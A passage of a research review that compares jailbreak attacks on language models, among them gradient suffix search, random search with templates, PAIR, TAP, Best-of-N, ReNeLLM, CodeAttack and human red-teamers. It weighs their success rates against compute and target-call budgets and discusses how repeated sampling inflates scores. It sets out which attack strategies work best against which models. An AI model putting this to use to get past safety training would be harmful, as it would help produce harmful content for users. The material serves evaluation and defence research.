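PRS also had an advantage in scoring. After each search, Boreiko and colleagues had the judge check prompts from ten evenly spaced points in the run, using only those that made the agreeing word more than 50% likely. They describe no extra chances for the other attacks. PAIR lost chances whenever Mixtral, its judge during the attack, accepted a reply that HarmBench's judge then rejected.

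The largest omission from the compute count is again preparation. Boreiko and colleagues print one PRS suffix that jailbroke Llama-2-7B after only $10^{14}$ FLOPs, or about nine steps. Nine random changes to a meaningless suffix would almost never achieve that, so the success must have come almost entirely from the ready-made template and starting suffix. On Vicuna, PRS ended up with the same few token pairs for nearly every request, which suggests that it hardly searched there.

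### What the template contributes

If PRS succeeds mainly because of its template, its success is little evidence of how well token search works. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the parts of PRS separately on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column adds self-transfer, which starts from the suffix found for an easier request. R2D2, introduced in HarmBench, is a model trained to resist GCG.

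| Target | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | – |
| Mistral-7B, shortened template | 70% | 100% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

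On GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, the template works without the search. On the Llama models, the template alone always fails, and adding the search raises the success rate from 0% to 100%. The template alone therefore can't explain the 93% that PRS averaged on Boreiko and colleagues' six Llama models, unless the change of judge and requests made an enormous difference.

Search can't make up for a poor template, however. R2D2 learned to refuse requests followed by an optimized suffix, and with the standard template even the full attack reached only 12%. A different template, which shows the model an example of compliance, reached 90% without search. On GPT-4o, the standard template scored 0% and random search barely improved on that, but a template rewritten for the model scored 72% alone and 100% with search and self-transfer. In both cases, someone had to notice that the standard template had failed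 and write a new one.

Self-transfer mainly saves compute. On Llama-3-8B, the search succeeded on every request even without self-transfer, but with it most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations. On Llama-2-7B, self-transfer also doubled the success rate within the limit of 10,000 iterations, a tenth of what Boreiko and colleagues allowed.

In a more recent experiment, the template accounted for more of the success. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software toolkit for optimizing prompts, attacked Gemma-3-12B with suffixes that were each optimized for a single request, then tried each suffix on 100 other requests. Of the eight additions to the basic attack that they compared, the PRS template helped most, raising every suffix above 60% on their scale of jailbreak success. They found that these scores came mainly from the template rather than the optimization. However, testing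 suffixes on new requests favors the template, which was written to work with any request.

### Token search without the template

Andriushchenko and colleagues' tables don't include random search without a template, which would be the fair comparison for GCG. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) come close to providing that comparison. They compared 33 existing methods at $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run and removed the template, the prepared suffix and the judge from PRS. Andriushchenko, one of the inventors of PRS, is a co-author of the paper.

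The task was to find a 15-token suffix that made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Without its template, PRS did far worse than GCG on all five models, with an average loss of 12.33 compared with 4.43. On Llama-2-7B, the loss was 9.82 for PRS and 4.15 for GCG. If these are per-token averages, as their size suggests, the typical probability of a desired token was about 1 in 63 with GCG and 1 in 18,000 with PRS, compared with 1 in 32,000 for a random guess from Llama-2's vocabulary.

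This task is much harder than the one PRS was designed for. In a jailbreak, PRS has to raise the probability of a single agreeing word, which the template has already made more likely. Panfilov and colleagues warn that an attack can rank low on random tokens and still be strong in practice. Still, the result suggests that random search was probably not the reason PRS beat GCG in Boreiko and colleagues' experiment, where PRS had a template and a prepared suffix and GCG had neither.

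Ben-Tov and Sharif's main experiment isolates the effect of the gradient better. They ran 14 suffix-search methods on four models, with the same loss, the same layout of request and suffix, and a cap of $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, about the compute used by one full GCG run. They used 15 harmful requests with three random seeds each, ranked the methods by the lowest loss each one reached, and averaged the ranks.

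| Method | How it shortlists token changes | Mean rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL, a variant of GCG | Gradient | about 3 |
| GCG | Gradient | about 4.5 |
| RAL, the same as PAL without the gradient | Random numbers | about 5 |

PAL and RAL differ only in their use of gradients, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of gradients, which comparing PRS with GCG can't do. The two-rank gap between them exceeds the 1.48 that Ben-Tov and Sharif's statistical test requires, so gradients did help. At least for suffix search, this refutes the strongest version of the claim about access, that gradients add nothing at any budget.

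The gradient helped only modestly, however. RAL did about as well as GCG, so a small change in how candidates are drawn mattered nearly as much as the gradient. The ranking by loss closely matched a ranking by jailbreak success, but ranks don't show how far apart the methods' success rates were. RAL did well while template-free PRS did poorly, which suggests that the search procedure matters too. RAL, like GCG, tests a batch of candidates and takes the best, while PRS tries one random change at a time.

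Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude from their results that gradients aren't necessary for finding effective suffixes. That is compatible with PAL's advantage, since gradients can be useful without being necessary. They also prefer random search because it uses less memory, which FLOPs don't measure.

### Why PAIR scores 13% in one study and 97% in the other

PAIR's 97% comes from Ehghaghi and colleagues' ten-step experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, and its 13% is Boreiko and colleagues' average over ten models. Both teams took their requests from HarmBench, but their experiments differed in almost every other way.

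| | Boreiko and colleagues | Ehghaghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Llama, Gemma, Starling, Vicuna | Qwen, Tulu3 |
| System prompt | Llama-2's safety prompt | None described |
| GCG's limit | 256,000 candidates | 1,280 candidates |
| PAIR's limit | 60 target calls | 10 target calls |
| PAIR's attacker model | Mixtral | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Final judge | HarmBench's, which reads the original request | Llama-3.1-8B, which reads the latest prompt |

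The budget can't explain PAIR's low score, because PAIR had six times as many target calls in the study where it did badly. The attacker model doesn't seem responsible either, since Mixtral was the best of the three attackers in the original PAIR paper, though Qwen2.5-7B wasn't among them. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) measures PAIR's success on 50 HarmBench requests for many pairs of attacker and target. A similar comparison that included both Mixtral and Qwen2.5-7B could show whether the attacker model explains the low score.

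The system prompt probably explains a good deal of GCG's lead over PAIR. HarmBench ran PAIR on Vicuna-13B with Mixtral as the attacker and the same judge and reply length, and PAIR succeeded on 59% of the standard requests. Boreiko and colleagues added the Llama-2 safety prompt and got 19%. Their test set also included about 100 requests that come with a supporting document, but failing on all of those would have lowered PAIR's 59% only to 39%. GCG fell much less, from 87% to 70%. A safety prompt may therefore favor GCG over PAIR, perhaps because PAIR's persuasive story has to compete with an explicit instruction to be safe, while GCG optimizes its suffix with that instruction already in place.

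The targets matter at least as much. Tulu3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from the same base model, which the Allen Institute and Meta trained separately. PAIR succeeded on 42% to 79% of HarmBench requests against the three trained versions of Tulu3, but on only 4% against Meta's version. The system prompt and the judge also differ between those figures, so Meta's safety training may account for only part of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have been an especially easy target. PAIR reached 50% against it with roughly the compute of one or two prompts, the first of which was the plain request.

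Token search doesn't necessarily have the advantage against stronger models. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that PAIR broke GPT-4.1 in fewer iterations than an adaptive attack that changes only a suffix, and suggests that strong models resist incoherent tokens. However, each PAIR iteration in that study includes many parallel calls, so PAIR did not necessarily use fewer calls.

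The choice of judge could explain some of the remaining difference. HarmBench's judge would not count a reply to a harmless rewrite of the request as a successful jailbreak, whereas Ehghaghi and colleagues' judge could, but it is unknown how often this helped PAIR.

The difference in GCG's budget explains better than any of these factors why GCG and PAIR changed places. GCG had 200 times as many candidates in Boreiko and colleagues' experiment as in Ehghaghi and colleagues'. Ten GCG steps in the latter took between $1.2$ and $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. That is less than PAIR's full run in Boreiko and colleagues' experiment and about 1% of GCG's. GCG had therefore barely begun its search in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment, while in Boreiko and colleagues' it used some 50 times PAIR's compute. The safety prompt and the judge pushed the results further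 in the same direction.

PRS might have done well even under the ten-step limit. Its median compute on Llama-2-7B was 14 to 28 times that of ten GCG steps, but on Llama-3-8B, with self-transfer, 200 iterations were enough for most requests and used about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test PRS, and Boreiko and colleagues didn't test plain templates, so neither study compared the two winning methods. Both methods rely on text that a person wrote in advance. If that text already jailbreaks the target, as it does with Vicuna, the suffix search would add compute and almost no successes.

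## Templates, attacker models and people at equal numbers of target calls

In August 2026, He and colleagues compared eleven black-box attacks under a shared limit on target calls. Best-of-N and one set of eight human-written templates each had a higher average success rate than all but one of the attacks that use an attacker model. Neither lead held on several newer models.

### Eleven attacks with at most 100 calls

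He and colleagues tested the attacks with the 200 standard requests from HarmBench. The targets were the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o. Each attack could call the target at most 100 times per request and stopped when Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the classifier in the PAIR paper, accepted a reply as a successful jailbreak. The seven attacks that need an attacker model all used Qwen2.5-7B, so none of them had the advantage of a stronger one.

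The experiment included no gradient-based attack, so it can't show whether gradients help, only how attacks that don't use them compare with one another. GCG searches on the attacker's own copy of the weights, so its target calls could be counted as one or as 256,000. At the higher count, a limit of 100 calls would stop it a fifth of the way through its first step.

The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the eleven attacks. The averages cover all five targets.

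| Attack | Most calls it can use | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (attacker model and ready-made scenarios) | 100 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| CodeAttack (templates) | 8 | 95.5 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| CipherChat (templates) | 5 | 84.5 | 76.5 | 96.0 | 88.5 |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 96.0 | 71.0 | 54.5 | 81.3 |
| TAP | 100 | 91.5 | 22.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |
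| PAIR | 100 | 79.5 | 30.5 | 78.5 | 60.8 |
| DeepInception (templates) | 8 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 24.1 |

The other four attacks, which all use attacker models, averaged between 28% and 66%. ReNeLLM, the exception at the top, is partly a template attack. Its attacker model rewords the request, and the program then puts the reworded request into a prepared scenario.

These figures understate how well the best templates do at equal numbers of calls, since CodeAttack used at most eight calls per request and the other attacks used up to 100. He et al. repeated the experiment on JailbreakBench's 100 requests and published the averages at smaller budgets. CodeAttack's eight templates succeeded on 91% of those requests. With ten calls, ReNeLLM reached 92%, TAP 45%, Best-of-N 38% and PAIR 37%.

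### Where the curves cross

TAP succeeds more often than Best-of-N at small budgets, but Best-of-N overtakes it as the budget grows. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of the HarmBench requests after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The gap at five calls is 34 requests, but the gap at 100 is only nine and could be due to chance. On JailbreakBench, where the figures are averages over all five targets, TAP led by nine points at five calls, the two tied at 30, and Best-of-N led by seven points at 100. TAP probably does better early because of its pruning. Best-of-N wastes many early calls but keeps improving with more samples.

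The ranking also depends on the target. On the two Llama models and GPT-4o, TAP averaged 90% after 100 calls and Best-of-N 81%. On the two gpt-oss models, Best-of-N again averaged about 81%, but TAP averaged only 40%. Best-of-N's 11-point lead in the overall average comes entirely from the gpt-oss models. He and colleagues note that these models refuse in a very uniform way, and suggest that this is why AutoDAN-Turbo, another attacker-model attack, did badly on them. The same explanation could apply to TAP, because an attack that learns from replies can learn little when every refusal reads the same. Best-of-N ignores the replies until one succeeds, so uniform refusals would not affect it in this way.

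Two details of the setup may have weakened the attacker models' results. The first is how PAIR was run. Its inventors recommend 30 conversations of three rounds each, but He et al. describe up to 100 revisions, each responding to the last reply, which seems to mean one long conversation. PAIR rose from last of eight attacks after one call to third after five, then fell to sixth by 100 calls. A long conversation may keep refining an approach that doesn't work, so fresh starts might have made better use of the later calls.

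TAP doesn't always use its 100 calls. In a repeat of the JailbreakBench experiment with Mistral-7B as the attacker model, TAP succeeded on 71% of requests against GPT-4o and made 18 calls on average. Under He and colleagues' rule, each failure counts as 100 calls, so the 29% of requests that failed should have raised the average to at least 29. Some runs must have ended early, probably because TAP's pruning left no prompts to continue with. The limit allowed restarting those runs, which could only have helped.

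The choice of attacker model made less difference than the choice of attack. On JailbreakBench, replacing Qwen with Mistral moved the averages by at most 11 points. On HarmBench, it raised AutoDAN from 28% to 49% but changed the other six attacks by about five points or less. But He and colleagues tested only small attacker models in this comparison.

A much smaller experiment also favors templates when both attacks get the same number of replies. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, the weakest of the three template sets above, with an attack in which the target model itself rewrites the request, using Vicuna-7B and 50 AdvBench requests. When the template got one reply and the rewriting attack got up to 25, rewriting succeeded more often, 64% to 32%. With five replies each, the template succeeded more often, 66% to 16%.

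Cutting the number of replies also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, and that change alone can account for its fall. If one search succeeds 16% of the time, five independent searches would succeed on about

$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^5 \approx 58\%$$

of requests, close to the 64% that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The rewriting attack had won at first because it had five chances against the template's one.

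### Saving target calls by spending attacker calls

ReNeLLM needs very few target calls because it rewrites and checks prompts before sending them to the target. After each rewrite, a filter checks whether the prompt still expresses the harmful request. If it doesn't, the attacker model tries again, up to ten times. The next table shows what four attacks needed to reach two success rates on Llama-3.1-8B with the JailbreakBench requests. Rainbow Teaming builds a varied collection of prompts and reuses the strategies that worked.

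| Attack | Target-call limit for 60% | Average attacker calls | Target-call limit for 90% | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | never | – |

At 60%, ReNeLLM is cheaper than PAIR if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. PAIR makes one attacker call for each target call, so its 7.1 attacker calls imply about 7.1 target calls on average. ReNeLLM makes six fewer target calls and ten more attacker calls. A call to a large commercial model costs far more than 1.7 times as much as a call to a 7-billion-parameter attacker. This calculation somewhat understates ReNeLLM's cost, because He and colleagues don't count the filter's calls.

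In another experiment from the same paper, the trade-off between target calls and attacker calls almost disappears. With Mistral as the attacker and Llama-3.1-70B as the target, ReNeLLM and PAIR both reached 60% on HarmBench. ReNeLLM used one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR used 3.79 attacker calls with a limit of seven target calls. Plain templates avoid the trade-off because they need no attacker model. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B with one target call.

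### Templates against newer models

The templates' lead shrinks or vanishes on the strongest models He and colleagues tested. In a further experiment, they allowed 20 target calls on the JailbreakBench requests and used GPT-4o as a strict judge. CodeAttack again used at most eight calls. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Target | CodeAttack | Best-of-N | TAP | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
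| gpt-oss-20b | 86 | 33 | 60 | 96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76 | 36 | 31 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 7 | 50 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 2 | 12 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 12 | 43 | 21 |

The templates' collapse must be due mainly to the three commercial systems, which may include filters as well as better-trained models, rather than to the new judge. On the two gpt-oss models, CodeAttack scored 86% and 76% with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 89% and 82% on the same requests with Llama Guard 4. TAP did best on two of the commercial systems and ReNeLLM did best on the third, Gemini, so attacks that can rewrite the request had the advantage.

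Templates did even worse in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the source of the round-by-round TAP and PAIR results cited earlier. Franco tested 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed transformations of each request, including encodings and role-play, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and in 17 on Claude Fable 5. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

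Franco reports template successes as a percentage of attempts, but TAP successes as a percentage of requests. Even if each of the 80 template successes came from a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5. TAP also had more target calls, up to about 24 per request compared with six for the templates. Even multiplied by four to allow for this, the template rates would still be well below TAP's.

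On Claude Fable 5.1, a persuasive rewrite by an attacker model, sent once and never revised, succeeded on 7.6% of requests, nearly as many as the 8.8% for TAP's full search. On the other two models, a single rewrite succeeded on only 3.0% and 0.4% of requests, far less often than TAP. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

### The work of writing templates

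A template attack needs few target calls partly because the count leaves out the work of the template's author, who probably tried many versions on some model. Someone using published templates doesn't have to repeat that work but does have to choose a good one. The three sets in the experiment had average success rates of 24%, 88% and 91%, so an attacker who chose a set at random could expect a rate of 68%, slightly below TAP's average. An attacker with enough target calls can instead try all 21 templates, which takes at most 21 calls and must succeed at least as often as the best set.

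A published template also tends to become less effective once developers respond to it, as OpenAI apparently did with the AIM template. JailbreakBench publishes successful prompts partly so that developers can train models to refuse them. An attacker model can write new prompts when the old ones stop working. The poor results of fixed templates on recent Claude models fit this pattern, although neither Franco nor He and colleagues tested whether the developers had trained on those templates.

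### Live testers

The human-written prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench are all fixed lists, written in advance. Their low scores on some models don't show that people would fail against those models, because a person can read a refusal, change approach and continue the conversation. Four studies compared live testers with automated attacks, but none gave both the same number of target calls.

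In the oldest study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four models that developers had specially hardened. The testers worked through a chat window on 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people could try each request, with at most 30 minutes per person and without seeing one another's attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if a second person and GPT-4o both judged it successful. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks at HarmBench's default settings on the three models with open weights. The table names the models by their defenses and gives success rates in percent.

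| Hardened model | Live testers | GCG | PAIR | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 68.3 |

On the fourth model, which is closed, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but they may have used a different system prompt.

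The testers did far better than GCG, even though GCG had full access to the models' internals and the testers had none. This doesn't settle the question about access, because the testers had other advantages. They could hold a conversation of any length, while every automated attack had to succeed with one message, and 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn. They could also choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison, and add that human testing costs orders of magnitude more.

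Their timings allow a rough estimate of that cost. A successful attack on the RR model took 13.9 minutes on average. If each failure took one tester the full 30 minutes, the average request took about 22 minutes, or \$18 at the \$50 an hour assumed earlier. PAIR would cost about 18 cents per request if it made 60 calls at the price in its own paper. The testers were therefore about 100 times as expensive per request, but they also succeeded nearly ten times as often. Each jailbreak would then cost about \$35 from the testers and \$3.30 from PAIR, though PAIR fails on many requests regardless of its lower price.

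The same testers seem to need few target calls. Li and colleagues released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each. Including abandoned attempts would raise that figure, but a person who thinks for several minutes between messages will never use as many calls as Best-of-N. Limiting target calls therefore favors people over programs, whereas limiting money does the reverse.

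The gap between human and automated attacks is smaller when automated attacks can also hold conversations. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports harmful replies in 76% of tests by human testers and 60% of tests with automatically translated prompts, both over several turns. In Afrikaans the figures were 89% and 69%, while in Kiswahili, where only one person took part, there was no significant difference. Some of the human testers' advantage may come from better translation, since success rates in the automated tests correlated strongly with translation quality.

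### A competition and a public test site

Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and people to break twelve defenses. Their results are not a direct comparison of the four methods, because they chose the attacks to suit each defense and never gave people the same task as the gradient-based attack. They tried the gradient-based attack on only one defense, a protective text added to the prompt, where it succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 98%. They set no common budget for these two attacks because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken at all.

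Human attackers were compared only with the evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The task was prompt injection, which differs from jailbreaking because the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. More than 500 people entered a competition with \$20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

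Hundreds of people attempted a typical scenario and could together make a very large number of submissions, while the search had a single run with no restarts. On defended versions of GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.3% of submissions succeeded (one in 77 to 500). Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the search considerably, since its results vary from run to run and it usually stops improving after 100 to 200 queries.

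Comparing the search with individual people is fairer, and the gap nearly disappears. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, while the other two people did worse than the search. The budgets still weren't equal, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public site with 30 challenges, such as getting a protected model to reveal a secret. Users who ran scripts solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some challenges, though, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times as fast as those who used scripts.

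Users chose their own method, and scripts accounted for only 5% of the cases. Those who can write a script probably already know more about attacking models. Mulla and colleagues also started by labeling any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries counts as a manual failure, and persistence counts in favor of automation. Users who combined scripts with manual sessions solved 63%, compared with 77% for those who used only scripts, but many in the combined group may have turned to a script because they had already failed by hand.

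## Repeated sampling and the scoring of attempts

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. An experimenter can score a prompt on one deterministic reply, on the most harmful of many random replies, or on the average score of those replies. The choice matters for comparing attacks, because researchers have often scored gradient-based attacks on one reply and other attacks on the most harmful of many.

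### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p = 5\%$, fifty tries produce at least one success with probability $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$. The probability that all $k$ tries succeed is $p^k$, which shrinks quickly as $k$ grows.

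| Chance per try | At least one of 10 | At least one of 50 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

The table applies to a single request, whereas a published success rate averages over many, so the average for one try doesn't determine the success rate for fifty. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of tries across 100 requests. If it has a 5% chance on every request, fifty tries at each will succeed on about 92 of them. If it always works on five requests and never on the rest, fifty tries at each will still succeed on only five.

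Commercial services may not give deterministic replies even at temperature 0. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching replies 98.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### When two success rates can be compared

In the NeurIPS 2025 position paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. They argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of probability and the test measures it accurately. In their view, jailbreak researchers often break the first condition, which is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with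 three-year survival under another.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues ran on Llama-2-13B-Chat. An attack that left the request unchanged and varied the target's sampling settings scored 89%, while GCG scored 31%. The first attack drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one for the judge. GCG got a single reply, to the suffix from the last of its 500 steps. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time, so the gap between 89% and 31% is weak evidence of which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced.

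They also repeated the sampling part of that experiment on two Llama-2 models, with 49 replies at every setting. The average success of a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but gave a small chance to some that had almost none. These changes cancel out in the average, but over 49 tries a small chance per reply greatly raises the odds of at least one success.

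Attacks also differ widely in how many replies they score per request. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number is usually one for GCG and up to 20 for AutoDAN, 85 for TAP, 90 for PAIR, and 10,000 for PRS and Best-of-N. The PAIR paper's comparison with GCG therefore gave PAIR up to 90 chances per request and GCG only one.

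The survey also helps interpret the human-template results in HarmBench, which are averages over 114 templates. An average of 0.1% on Llama-2-7B means that trying all 114 templates could have succeeded on at most about 11% of requests, or 17% if the average was rounded down from just under 0.15%. GCG's 34.5% on that model would still be higher.

### Moving compute from search to sampling

Beyer and colleagues asked how an attacker with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between improving a prompt and sampling more replies to it. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and two other attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests, kept every intermediate prompt, and sampled many replies to each at temperature 0.7. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, a model that rates harm from 0 to 1, and counted a rating above 0.5 as a success.

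The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two hardened models. One was Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. The other was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

An earlier version of the paper, *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, gives the gains from extra sampling for each attack on Llama 3.1 8B.

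| Attack | Reduction in FLOPs for the same success | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 2.7-fold | 16 points |
| AutoDAN | 8.9-fold | 21 points |
| GCG | 137.5-fold | 37 points |

The largest reported gain at equal FLOPs is 37 points in the final version, but 35, 47 or 48 points in different places in the earlier text. The largest reported savings are about a hundredfold in both versions.

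GCG gains most from repeated sampling because a standard run spends 250 steps optimizing the suffix and then draws only one reply, although a reply takes far less compute than a step. On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs and a reply of 256 tokens takes $3.8 \times 10^{12}$, so fifty replies take less compute than one step. PAIR has less to gain because it already draws a reply at every step. AutoDAN's steps take even more compute than GCG's, but its handwritten templates succeeded on 71% of requests with a single reply, which left little room for improvement.

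These figures narrow the compute gap between GCG and PAIR. Beyer and colleagues ran PAIR for 20 steps at about $10^{14}$ FLOPs each, so a full GCG run used about 40 times as much compute as a full PAIR run. Dividing each total by its reported reduction factor gives about $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs for GCG and $7 \times 10^{14}$ for PAIR. With enough sampling, both attacks could match their usual success rates with roughly the same compute. Much of GCG's reputation for inefficiency comes from running a long search and then testing the result only once.

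However, the low-compute version of GCG does very little searching. A budget of $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs covers one GCG step and about 70 replies, or no steps and about 160 replies. The reduction in compute is therefore evidence that sampling takes little compute, not that gradient steps do. To see what the search adds, we need to hold the number of replies constant. The next table does this with results from several of the paper's experiments, using 50 replies per request except where noted. The FLOPs are estimates from the per-step compute on Llama 3.1 8B.

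| Prompt sampled | FLOPs per request | Llama 3.1 8B | Deeply aligned Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | 46% | 4% (100 replies) |
| GCG suffix after 5 steps | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 46% | 4% |
| PAIR prompt after 20 steps | $2.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 36% | 12% |
| GCG suffix after 250 steps | $8 \times 10^{16}$ | 65% or 79% | 37% or 52% |

Two experiments in the paper give different results for the full GCG run, and the table shows both. With a single reply, the full run scored 32% or 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. The plain request scored higher with 50 replies, using about one four-hundredth of the compute. PAIR's final prompts did worse than the plain request on that model. An experimenter who never sampled the plain request could easily have credited either attack with successes that required no attack.

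The results for the deeply aligned model were the opposite. Sampling the plain request 1,000 times succeeded on only 9% of requests, while the full GCG run raised the rate to 37%, or 52% with 50 replies. The long search was worthwhile here and worked far better than PAIR. But little worked against the model with circuit breakers. The full GCG run with 50 replies reached about 12%, no better than sampling the plain request 1,000 times, which used a twentieth of the budget.

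To check whether each attack's prompts improve during a run, Beyer and colleagues also sampled 50 replies at each step and compared them with replies to the first prompt. Only GCG's prompts, and to a lesser extent PAIR's, improved consistently. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer refusals. Once a model complied, later prompts were no more likely than early ones to get a truly harmful answer. Sampling therefore complements the search by giving the attacker several compliant answers to choose from.

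The results don't support a general claim that gradient search is efficient or inefficient. It wastes compute on a model that will answer the plain request within a few dozen tries, but on the deeply aligned model it found prompts that sampling alone could not replace. Beyer and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they ran PAIR as a single conversation with Vicuna-13B as the attacker, so a stronger version of PAIR might have done better.

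The compute formula also leaves out the judge. An attacker who draws 100 replies has to find the harmful one, and a judge with 7 billion parameters that reads 600 tokens uses about twice as much compute as writing the reply. Including the judge would cut GCG's 137.5-fold saving to somewhere between 40-fold and 70-fold. Human raters found that the judge had wrongly accepted over 40% of the replies they reviewed, although sampling still helped after a correction for these errors.

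Plain requests also did surprisingly well when Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of JailbreakRadar's 160 questions from Llama-2-7B at a temperature of 2. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the questions. In JailbreakRadar's own tests on the same model, PRS reached 88%, while GCG and PAIR stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, and many of the questions are mild, so 83% isn't typical. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably ask that any attack scored on its best attempt first beat plain resampling.

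### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the success of Best-of-N follows a regular curve,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}@N) \approx a N^{-b},$$

where $\text{ASR}@N$ is the success rate after $N$ tries, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the attack and the target. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive nearly the same curve from the way requests differ. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The growth in success then depends mainly on how many requests have a chance close to zero, which a parameter $\alpha$ describes. A small $\alpha$ means many nearly hopeless requests and slow growth.

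Their estimator, SABER, predicts the success rate at a large $N$ from a smaller number of tries $n$:

$$\text{ASR}@N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

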